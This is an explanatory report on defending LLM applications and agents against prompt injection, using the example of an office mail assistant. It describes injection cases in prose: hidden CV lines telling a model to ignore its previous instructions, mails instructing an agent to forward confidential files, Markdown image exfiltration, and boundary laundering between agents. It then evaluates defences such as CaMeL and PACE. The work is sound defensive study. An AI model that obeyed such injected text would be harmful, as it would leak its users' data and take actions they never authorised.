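# Securing LLM Applications: Controls in the Product and Monitoring by the Security Operations Centre

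## How LLM applications work and how they are attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, how the text is likely to continue. On its own, it produces only text. An LLM application is software built around a model that interprets requests, produces text or chooses actions. Examples include a chat assistant on a bank's website, a tool that writes code inside a programmer's editor, and a service that sorts and answers email. If the model plans and carries out several steps with little human direction, the application is an agent.

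An attacker can sometimes change what an LLM application does by leaving a few sentences of ordinary English where the model will read them, without finding a bug in the code or stealing a password. Developers build defences against this into the application, which act while it runs. Many organisations also have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their systems, including LLM applications, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Both developers and the SOC need to know where text enters the application and where the application acts on it.

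### One request in eight stages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide the path of a request into eight stages. Their scheme is abstract, so this section uses the example of an office assistant that can read an employee's incoming mail, search the company's documents and send mail in the employee's name. The employee asks whether the supplier has replied about the delivery date and whether the date fits the company's contract.

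At stage 1 the question reaches the client, the program that coordinates everything else. At stage 2 the client asks which tools are available. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name; the assistant has tools for searching mail, searching documents and sending mail. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the client asks over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connector for every database and mailbox. Their analysis does not depend on MCP, and they expect it to apply to other protocols.

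At stage 3 the client sends the model one long text containing the employee's question, descriptions of the tools, and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. Users normally do not see this prompt.

Further material can come from stores outside the model, which Zhang and colleagues mark as a side stage, 3*. One use of such a store is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. The application searches a collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the best matches to the text. To compare meanings, it turns every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and keeps the embeddings in a vector database. Passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. Another use is memory, in which the application saves notes from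 earlier sessions and brings them back later.

At stage 4 the model returns output that is usually not yet meant for the employee. Here it is a plan and a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as "search the inbox for mail from this supplier". The model cannot open the inbox itself, so the client runs the search at stage 5. The client adds the result to the text at stage 6, gets a final answer from the model at stage 7 and shows it to the employee at stage 8.

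Stages 3, 3*, 4 and 5 can repeat. The question about the supplier probably needs two rounds, one to fetch the mail and one to find the contract, and an agent on a long task may need many more. Some products also leave stages out; a chatbot with no tools has no stage 5.

By the end, the employee has written very little of the model's input. The rest came from the developer, tool descriptions, company documents, perhaps old notes, and in this case an email from someone outside the company. Every action the client takes at stage 5 results from text that the model produced at stage 4.

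### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's intent. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a financial agent to discard its safety guidelines, says the agent is now in debug mode, and asks for the last ten credit card numbers the system processed.

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's text arrives inside content that the model reads, so the attacker needs no access to the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV asking the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter's software supplies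 the CV only to be assessed, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

Indirect injection can enter an application at several points. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, it enters through retrieval at stage 3*, when an agent summarises a product review from a stored web page. The page contains hidden text with a false claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and an instruction to pay it. In another example, it enters through a tool's output at stage 5, when a mail search returns a message containing a false notice that the search has failed and an instruction to delete a project folder to clear the cache. An attacker can also plant a false medical record in an agent's long-term memory, which can cause harm much later, when a clinician asks the same agent about a dose.

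Attackers can improve their chances through the format and position of their text as well as its content. They can imitate the markers that developers use to show where a document ends, so that whatever follows looks like a new instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that models tend to give extra weight to what comes last in the prompt. An application that appends tool results at the end therefore puts text from outside sources in that position. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that runs hacking courses, describes instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, which a human reviewer would miss.

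For example, an outsider might send an employee who uses the office assistant a mail that looks like routine correspondence about an order. Further down, the mail contains an instruction for the assistant to find the confidential price list and forward it to an address given below. The next morning, the employee asks for a summary of unread mail. The client fetches the messages at stage 5 and adds the outsider's instruction to the prompt with the rest of the mail. If the model follows it, the next tool call searches the company's documents for the price list, and the one after that mails the file out. The employee may well still get the summary. Reading mail, searching documents and sending mail are all part of the assistant's normal work.

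Attackers already send similar emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. This finding does not establish how often such attempts work.

### Why no parameterised query exists for a model

David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because SQL injection has a proper fix and people who make the comparison will expect one for prompt injection too. Security engineers, who have known about SQL injection for nearly thirty years, tend to make this comparison when they first encounter prompt injection.

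Applications query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written application builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, for example between quotation marks as the name of the customer to find. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the name early, followed by a second command, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database parses the command without using the value, so nothing in the value can alter the command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently.

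A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the word or fragment of a word that the model predicts at each step. The system prompt, the employee's question and the outsider's mail reach the model as a single sequence. Developers can wrap the mail in tags that mark it as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, and David C grants that such measures make attacks harder. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and neither measure gives the model a built-in separation between instructions and data.

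David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The office assistant fits this description because it has permission to send company files, and the outsider, who does not, gets it to send them. David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only make the confusion rarer and its consequences smaller. An organisation should therefore work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If it cannot accept the risk that remains after its precautions, the task may be unsuitable for an LLM.

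This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof of impossibility. David C writes cautiously that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The argument also leaves open how often attacks succeed. A confusable model might fall for one injection in a thousand or every second one, which matters a great deal to anyone running it. But the argument weakens the case for any design that treats the model's resistance as a guarantee. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has come to much the same view. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach.

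David C's worry about the comparison comes partly from the history of SQL injection. It became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then, a great many websites used databases, and their builders had not dealt with the problem. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now putting generative AI into most of their applications, and the same could happen again.

### The ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list

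OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, with prompt injection ranked first. It ranked the risks mostly by a vote of practitioners, with incident data as a smaller check. SC Media, a security news site, lists the ten risks in order, and HackerDNA explains each one. In plain terms, they are:

| Rank | Risk | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. |
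| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data, in an answer or through another channel such as a log or a tool call. |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from a third party is malicious, or somebody has tampered with it. |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts training data, stored documents or the model itself, so that the harmful behaviour is built in. |
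| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that cost an attacker little set off computation that costs the operator a lot, or that brings the service down. |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces a wrong answer that is credible enough for a person or another program to act on. |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users get hold of system prompts, tool descriptions or other text that developers meant only for the model. |
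| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval and memory let attackers plant results or learn about other people's documents. |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software displays or runs the model's output without checking it, for example as a web page or a database command. |

A single attack can involve several of the ten entries. The mail to the office assistant is a prompt injection, the leak of the price list is a disclosure of sensitive information, and whether the first leads to the second depends on how much agency the assistant has. Attackers often use hidden context exposure to prepare for other attacks. An attacker who has extracted the tools' names and input formats can write a much more precise injection, which is one reason OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the system prompt and to keep passwords out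 of it.

HackerDNA counts seven of the ten risks on the list as familiar web problems in a new setting. Improper output handling, for example, is ordinary injection in which the malicious input passes through the model first, and excessive agency resembles the problem of accounts with too many privileges. HackerDNA suggests that improper output handling dropped from fifth place to tenth because web developers already know how to fix it. LLM applications therefore do not need an entirely new set of defences. The new difficulty is mostly with prompt injection, at the top of the list, because the established fix for other kinds of injection is not available for it.

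The list covers the model only as a component of an application. OWASP keeps a second list, first published in December 2025, for the model as an actor with its own tools and memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security testing, advises anyone running something close to an agent to use both lists, and the office assistant fits that description.

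### What a SOC does, and how detecting differs from preventing

The NCSC's *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)* acknowledges that prevention is the main aim of cyber security but does not always succeed. The SOC's purpose is to limit the damage by detecting and responding to attacks that get past the preventive controls. In another NCSC article, *To SOC or not to SOC?*, David S explains that the SOC is often a separate team from the people who run the service, so that those who manage a system are not the only ones checking its records. Analysts sort through alerts and decide which to investigate. Engineers maintain the tools and connect new systems to them.

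The central tool is usually a SIEM, short for security information and event management. ASD's ACSC, in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre, defines it as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. Logs are the running records that computers, networks and applications keep of what they do. The SIEM gathers them in one place and converts them to a common format, since one system may label a sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress". It then compares events with a baseline of normal activity and with rules that the team has written. A match produces an alert. (SOAR platforms, the other half of the title, automate parts of the response.)

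A SIEM can miss real attacks if its logs are incomplete or its rules are too lax. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so sees nothing that happens on the other two. If the rules are too sensitive, the SIEM can raise so many false alarms that analysts miss a real attack or respond to it late. ASD's ACSC considers excessive false alarms the more common failure, because teams like to collect everything.

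Prevention blocks an action before it happens, as when a login page refuses a wrong password. The decision must be immediate and use only the information available at that moment, and a mistaken refusal interrupts somebody's work. Detection, such as a rule that raises an alert after two hundred failed logins from one address, can wait and combine individually harmless-looking events from several systems. However, the harm may be complete before an analyst opens the alert, and a rule cannot detect an event that no system recorded.

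Zhang and colleagues base their case for monitoring LLM applications on the same admission as the NCSC's, that security failures cannot be entirely prevented. All complex software has defects and models fail in ways that nobody can fully rule out, so they argue that operators should treat security failures as a normal condition of running these systems. That is hard to dispute, but it does not support their further claim that the lack of system-level monitoring is the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment, ahead of any shortcoming in the models' capability. The fact that prevention will sometimes fail is a reason for somebody to watch these systems, but not evidence that watching will work or that it deserves more effort than limiting the damage in advance.

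Faults in conventional software usually produce explicit symptoms, such as an error message or a crash, which engineers can recognise by well-defined signatures. Attacks on a model tend to produce failures that depend on context. If an attacker tricks an LLM office assistant into emailing out a price list, for example, the tool call is valid and the mail server reports success. Whether the security operations centre can distinguish this from an employee sending the file on purpose depends on what the application has recorded about the text that led to the email.

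## Limiting what the model is able to do

The outsider's mail was dangerous because the office assistant could search the company's documents and send mail while processing the outsider's words. A developer can remove that combination with deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary code enforces regardless of what the model decides. If an injection leads the model to request the price list, the code refuses the tool call. David C advises developers to focus more on such limits than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

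### Least privilege

Least privilege is the old rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an agent's data and tools. The agent's access to files and databases should never exceed that of the user it works for, and developers should restrict it further where they can. Tools should have as few capabilities as possible. For example, the standard `find` command can run code on the files it matches, so an agent that only needs to find files should get a purpose-built search tool.

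This alone stops some direct injections. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot can file returns, and the software restricts each session to the logged-in customer's orders. If a customer gets the model to try to file a return for somebody else's order, the call fails.

Indirect injection is harder to contain this way, because the user is honest and may have wide permissions. David C therefore passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022. When a model processes text from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An outsider can email the employee but cannot search the company's documents or write in the employee's name. Once the outsider's email is in the prompt, the assistant should not be able to do either.

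That rule would stop the theft of the price list, but it would also stop the assistant from answering the employee's question about the supplier's delivery date, which requires it to read the supplier's mail and then look up the contract. Fetching the contract first would put confidential text in the same prompt as the supplier's mail, which is safe only if the assistant then has no way of sending anything out. A developer who applies the rule to the whole assistant removes most of its usefulness. The developer can instead divide the work so that only the part that reads outside text loses its privileges.

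### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways of restricting an agent. All six require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security guarantees with current language models, so each pattern makes the agent more secure by limiting the tasks it can do.

The **action-selector** is the most restrictive design. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order, and never receives the result, so text in the result cannot influence it. Such an agent cannot summarise a document or answer a question about it, and the developer has to foresee every request the agent should handle.

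In **plan-then-execute**, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a second email, but it can change the text of the first. Even a short list of tools can be risky if the attacker controls their inputs. For example, an agent whose plan is only to find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive. The pattern cannot be used for tasks in which the result of one tool call determines which tool to call next.

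**Map-reduce** sends each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers. In a search for this month's invoices, a malicious file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a fake invoice. Similarly, a dishonest CV can improve its own score but cannot discredit other candidates. The pattern does not suit tasks that need free text from the documents or a comparison of their wording.

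Willison's **dual LLM** pattern, from 2023, is more flexible. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, and the privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without receiving its contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when the call runs. An injection can still corrupt the value. For example, a reply drafted by the quarantined model may contain confidential text encoded in invisible characters. The privileged model also cannot adapt its plan to the text's contents.

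In **code-then-execute**, the model writes a complete program instead of a plan. The program can contain loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models. It can handle more varied tasks than a fixed plan, but only if the model includes code for the situations that arise. Untrusted data can still corrupt the content of whatever the program sends.

**Context minimisation** is a defence against malicious text in a user's message, whether the user wrote it or pasted it in. For example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a request for a quote into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. The prompt then no longer contains any instruction from the message to offer a huge discount. However, the answer cannot take account of any wording or circumstances that the query left out.

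The researchers recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications. They expect that fixed plans would make a mail and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. That is plausible for requests such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday, but much less so for an assistant that has to work through an inbox unaided.

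### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on the dual LLM pattern and adds checks on the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how it works. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to reply to a supplier's latest mail with the information the supplier requested.

First, the privileged model writes a program. It receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. In simplified form, the program might be:

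```
mail = read_latest_mail("supplier")
question = quarantined_model("What does this mail ask for?", mail)
document = search_documents(question)
answer = quarantined_model("Answer from the document", question, document)
send_mail(mail.sender, answer)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It passes the mail to the quarantined model, which can only return a value. If the mail contains an instruction to delete a folder, the folder is not deleted, because no line of the program deletes folders. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that tool calls can follow only the paths in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of an existing "if" the program takes, but it cannot add a branch.

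While the program runs, the interpreter records where each value came from, which other values it depends on, and who may read it. Here `answer` depends on the supplier's mail and a company document, so it inherits the restrictions of both.

Finally, the interpreter checks a security policy before each tool call. A malicious supplier could turn `question` into a request for the confidential price list, and control-flow integrity would not prevent the leak, because the program already contains a search and a send. A policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who is not authorised to read it. Here, `answer` derives from the price list, which the supplier is not permitted to read, so the interpreter blocks the last line.

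### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated offices, banks, chat systems and travel services. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Attackers never succeeded with the kind of injection that CaMeL is meant to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent.

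An independent rerun found a much larger drop in completed tasks when the policies were on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. When no attack was present, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of tasks without policies, but 37.5% with policies on either model. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is wide (about 27 percentage points either way for the 37.5% figure), but the policies had made many tasks impossible.

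The policies appeared to add little protection. With GPT-5.2, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs without policies, and none succeeded in 231 completed runs with them. Garby and colleagues explain that the difference is so small because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In those cases, the fixed plan defeats the attack before any policy applies.

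Attacks that falsify data without adding instructions give a different result. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes text that imitates the markers between pieces of data, so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. In the office assistant, such text might make part of an outsider's mail look like a separate message from a known supplier with new bank details. In the paper's experiments, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's fixed plan alone. Adding policies with normal tracking reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the software lost the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Strict tracking, which also follows the influence of untrusted data through the program's conditions, reduced it to zero. The policies are therefore more useful than AgentDojo's usual attacks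 suggest, provided that the tracking works. However, writing complete policies is much harder for a real company than for a benchmark.

The tracking has other gaps. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make it count as trusted. They also constructed a leak through a variable that the program leaves unchanged. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition, such as a bank balance above some threshold, causes the program to change it. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was not met. Another leak exploits CaMeL's retries after errors. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of information, and enough retries can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two such side channels. A deterministic control can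 still be consistently wrong if its code has a bug.

Some attacks are outside CaMeL's scope. It does not try to prevent a poisoned document from producing a false summary, because the harm is then in the text and not in a tool call. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in an attacker's words, they become part of the planning prompt. It also gives little protection when the user asks an agent to follow a document. For example, "Pay the bill in this file" gives the file's author control over a payment. One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this type, which its developers had excluded from the threats they meant to cover. The other was probably not a real attack, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as following the injection.

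#### When one agent gives work to another

Companies increasingly divide tasks among several agents, and securing each agent with CaMeL does not secure the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. They planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

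The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that included an extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of more than one agent has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

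Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned, and the receiving agent's planner never receives the data values. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, the two newest models, though the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large public tests. They ran all their experiments without security policies, so the zero rate applies to hijacked plans but not to falsified data.

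The loss of function is smaller with better models. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures happened because a task turned out, partway through, to need a step that the agent's program did not contain.

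### CaMeL's successors

Other recent systems try to keep the protection while giving up less functionality. RANDORI, built by Garby and colleagues, also has the model write a program and uses labels to track the source of every value. The model first tests its program on a simulated bank, so that error messages influenced by an attacker cannot affect its next attempt. The program can declare in advance that a particular piece of outside data is trusted, such as the contents of a bill, and each such exception is visible in the code. The team also produced machine-checked proofs that information cannot leak past the labels in programs without such exceptions, apart from what an observer learns when a program fails to finish.

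RANDORI completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with three models, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were runs of the same case, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Disallowing exceptions blocked that attack too, but completion fell by about ten percentage points with the two models tested.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call just before it runs. It turns the user's authenticated request into a permission that the model's own text cannot widen. The check covers what the call would do and whether secret or untrusted data could influence it. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. However, Li and colleagues describe two versions,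 and their proofs apply fully only to the stricter one. The version they tested can restore a call that one of the checks has blocked.

Progent applies rules to the name and arguments of each tool call. Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, tested Progent on a small open model, where it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It used a language model to repeatedly rewrite injections based on which ones worked. On one small model, five defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks close to zero, but only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones.

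The table gathers the main results. The tests differ in their models, tasks and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking.

| System | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, with policies | Same | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI | Same | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell | Chat tasks, cited by Garby and colleagues | 38%, against 71% with its policies off | 0 of 105 |
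| Multi-CaMeL, no policies | Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | About 14 points fewer than undefended, on the maintenance tasks | 0 of 949 for each model |
| PACE, tested version | Li, Wang and colleagues, eight benchmarks | At most 3 points fewer than undefended | Lowest or tied in 76 of 79 comparisons |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, small open model | 27% under attack, against 45% undefended | 4.2% |

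AgentDojo makes systems that plan in advance look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and in which the agent must also follow some harmless instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models, so its attack success rate of zero means little. Progent completed 3% to 25%, DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan, 12% to 37%, and undefended agents 10% to 60%. The models tested were old, but a newer one would not remove CaMeL's difficulty, because a program written in advance cannot include a step that nobody could have foreseen.

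### Controlling where output goes

A secure plan can still leak data through the answer on the employee's screen. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a formatting notation that can include images from web addresses. An injection can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains confidential text. The window fetches the image automatically, and the attacker can then read the text in the server's records. An ordinary link can leak the text in the same way if the employee clicks it.

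This affects the office assistant even when it only summarises mail. The quarantined model has the whole inbox in its prompt, so one malicious message could make the model encode the contents of another in an image address. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, because showing the summary is part of the plan. For their tests of falsified data, the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to also cover the final answer.

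To close this route, developers can make the window display the model's output as plain text, with special characters encoded so that the browser does not treat them as commands. They can also stop the window from loading images and link previews automatically, and remove invisible characters. If the product needs images or links, the code can permit only addresses on a short list of specific trusted destinations. The list should not admit every address on a large public hosting service, since an attacker may be able to open an account there. Web developers have long used output encoding and lists of permitted sources against malicious scripts, and neither depends on recognising an injection.

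The same approach works for email. If the code lets the assistant write only to company addresses and established contacts, a request to send the price list to an unknown address fails. Employees would then have to write to new customers themselves. The restriction also doesn't stop the assistant from writing to an established contact whose account an attacker controls, or from asking a colleague to approve something dangerous.

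Output that goes to other software needs a strict format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could convert untrusted documentation into a formal description of the available functions, so that a coding agent does not read the original. Limiting function names to 30 characters leaves little room for an injection. The agent loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

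### Sandboxes and quotas

Some agents write and run their own code, so the developer cannot list their possible actions in advance. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network connections the code can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a sandbox would not make an agent that analyses a company database with Python less useful, because the analysis needs few outside connections. But the agent can still reveal confidential figures in the chart or table it returns.

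Sandboxing works less well for a software engineering agent. Restricting the agent to trusted documentation and code makes it much less useful, and the code it writes eventually leaves the sandbox. If a hijacked agent cannot contact an attacker's server, it can add code that does so to the program it is working on. It can also add a reference to a malicious package, which the developer may then install when the program fails to build.

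Quotas limit how much an application can do or spend, whatever the reason. PACE includes a budget and an expiry time in the permission it derives from each request. Li and colleagues tested PACE's components and credit most of its security to the group of checks that includes the budget, but that does not show how much the budget itself contributes. Quotas are mainly useful against unbounded consumption, a risk on OWASP's 2026 list, and against agents stuck in a loop. A limit of twenty emails an hour would stop the office assistant from spamming every customer, but it would not protect the price list, because that fits in one message.

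### Human approval

When code cannot decide whether an action is legitimate, the application can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL and some related systems do this when untrusted data would drive a sensitive action. The tool call always waits for an answer, but the answer depends on the user's attention.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. People also cannot judge what they do not understand, such as a series of system commands, or what they cannot see, such as data in invisible characters. Checking a long email on a voice assistant before it is sent is a considerable burden. Narisetty and colleagues also expect frequent requests to cause approval fatigue. These warnings are reasonable, but they rest on argument and general research into mental fatigue. Neither team measured how often people approve an agent's actions without reading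 them.

Two papers provide indirect evidence. AgentDyn found that agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that they had to be instructed not to, so a product with open-ended tasks could produce a great many requests. Progent simulated a user who automatically approves every change to its rules, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, it still kept attack success between about 0.5% and 4.2%. The simulation is a poor substitute for a study of real users, but it is sensible for developers to design on the assumption that users will approve everything.

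Approval should work best when it is rare and the request contains what the user needs to judge it. If the window names the confidential price list and an unfamiliar outside address, the employee has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, particularly if they only asked for a summary. A generic prompt such as "Allow the assistant to continue?" leaves out those details. The code should take the file and address from the actual tool call, since the injection could have shaped a description written by the model.

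### What the mail assistant loses

How much the office assistant must be restricted depends on what the employee asks it to do. If the employee wants a summary of unread mail, a fixed plan is enough to stop the assistant from forwarding a company file, because the plan doesn't include searching the company's documents or sending mail. The employee loses almost nothing, even if automatic image loading is also blocked. The summary may still contain false information from the outsider.

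The system can also still answer the question about the delivery date. Its plan is to read the supplier's mail, have a quarantined model extract the date, find the contract and compare the two. No step sends anything, so an injection could cause a wrong answer or an irrelevant search but could not send the contract to the supplier.

To reply with information that a correspondent requests, the model must be able to search and to send mail. Here, the policy on who may read the price list stops the theft. It works only if somebody has labelled the file correctly, and if the company treats unlabelled files as confidential, it also blocks the sending of an unlabelled brochure. The employee can approve such cases individually, but may get into the habit of approving them without checking.

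The hardest request to secure is "deal with whatever needs doing in my inbox". The employee hasn't named an action, so the assistant has to work out what to do from the mail, where an outsider's instruction looks much like the work it is supposed to do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often on tasks of this kind than on those where the user specifies the action. A strict plan would prevent the assistant from doing the job, and approving each step would leave the employee doing much of it. A developer who wants to offer this function anyway has to rely partly on the model, or on a filter in front of it, to recognise a malicious message.

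## Filtering text and training the model to resist

An assistant that finds its tasks by reading an inbox has to act on outside text, but developers can make it less likely to follow malicious instructions there. The application can mark outside text before the model reads it, and the model's developer can train the model not to follow instructions in such text. The application's developer can also filter text before or after the model with a classifier or pattern check, though the filter may miss attacks or block harmless text. None of these measures gives a guarantee like that of a fixed plan, so their value depends on how often they fail and how often they obstruct honest users.

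### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, alters outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from the developer's instructions. For example, the client gives the model an altered copy of the supplier's mail. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text.

The mildest variant, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the mail. Datamarking puts an unusual character between words throughout the mail. Encoding converts the mail into a code such as Base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes it while reading. Encoded text looks least like an instruction, but weaker models misread it and give the employee a worse summary.

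Spotlighting works with a rented model because the developer only changes the prompt. However, the model still has to read the mail to summarise it, and may follow instructions it finds there. With delimiting, the software should generate a new random marker for each request so that an outsider cannot imitate it.

Some evidence comes from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Its defences included spotlighting, classifiers, a detector for signs that the model had drifted from its task, and a second model acting as judge. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), an October survey of injection research, found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and one other contest achieved their goal. That figure pools several defences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spotlighting. It also counts every failed draft of an attack, whereas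 a company mainly cares whether somebody eventually gets through.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

Training can teach a model to give some parts of its prompt more authority than others. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training uses examples with conflicting instructions and rewards responses that follow the instruction from the source with more authority.

Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranking from several vendors' documents. The model maker's fixed rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the developer's prompt and then the user's message. Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from other agents and text that a user quotes in a message have no authority. CaMeL, by contrast, treats quoted text as part of a trusted request.

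When the application runs, the model receives an ordinary prompt with markers showing where each part came from, and returns an ordinary answer or tool call. The ranking is only a learned tendency, so it can fail on a particular prompt without producing an error. It also depends on the markers, so counterfeit markers in a tool's output can override it.

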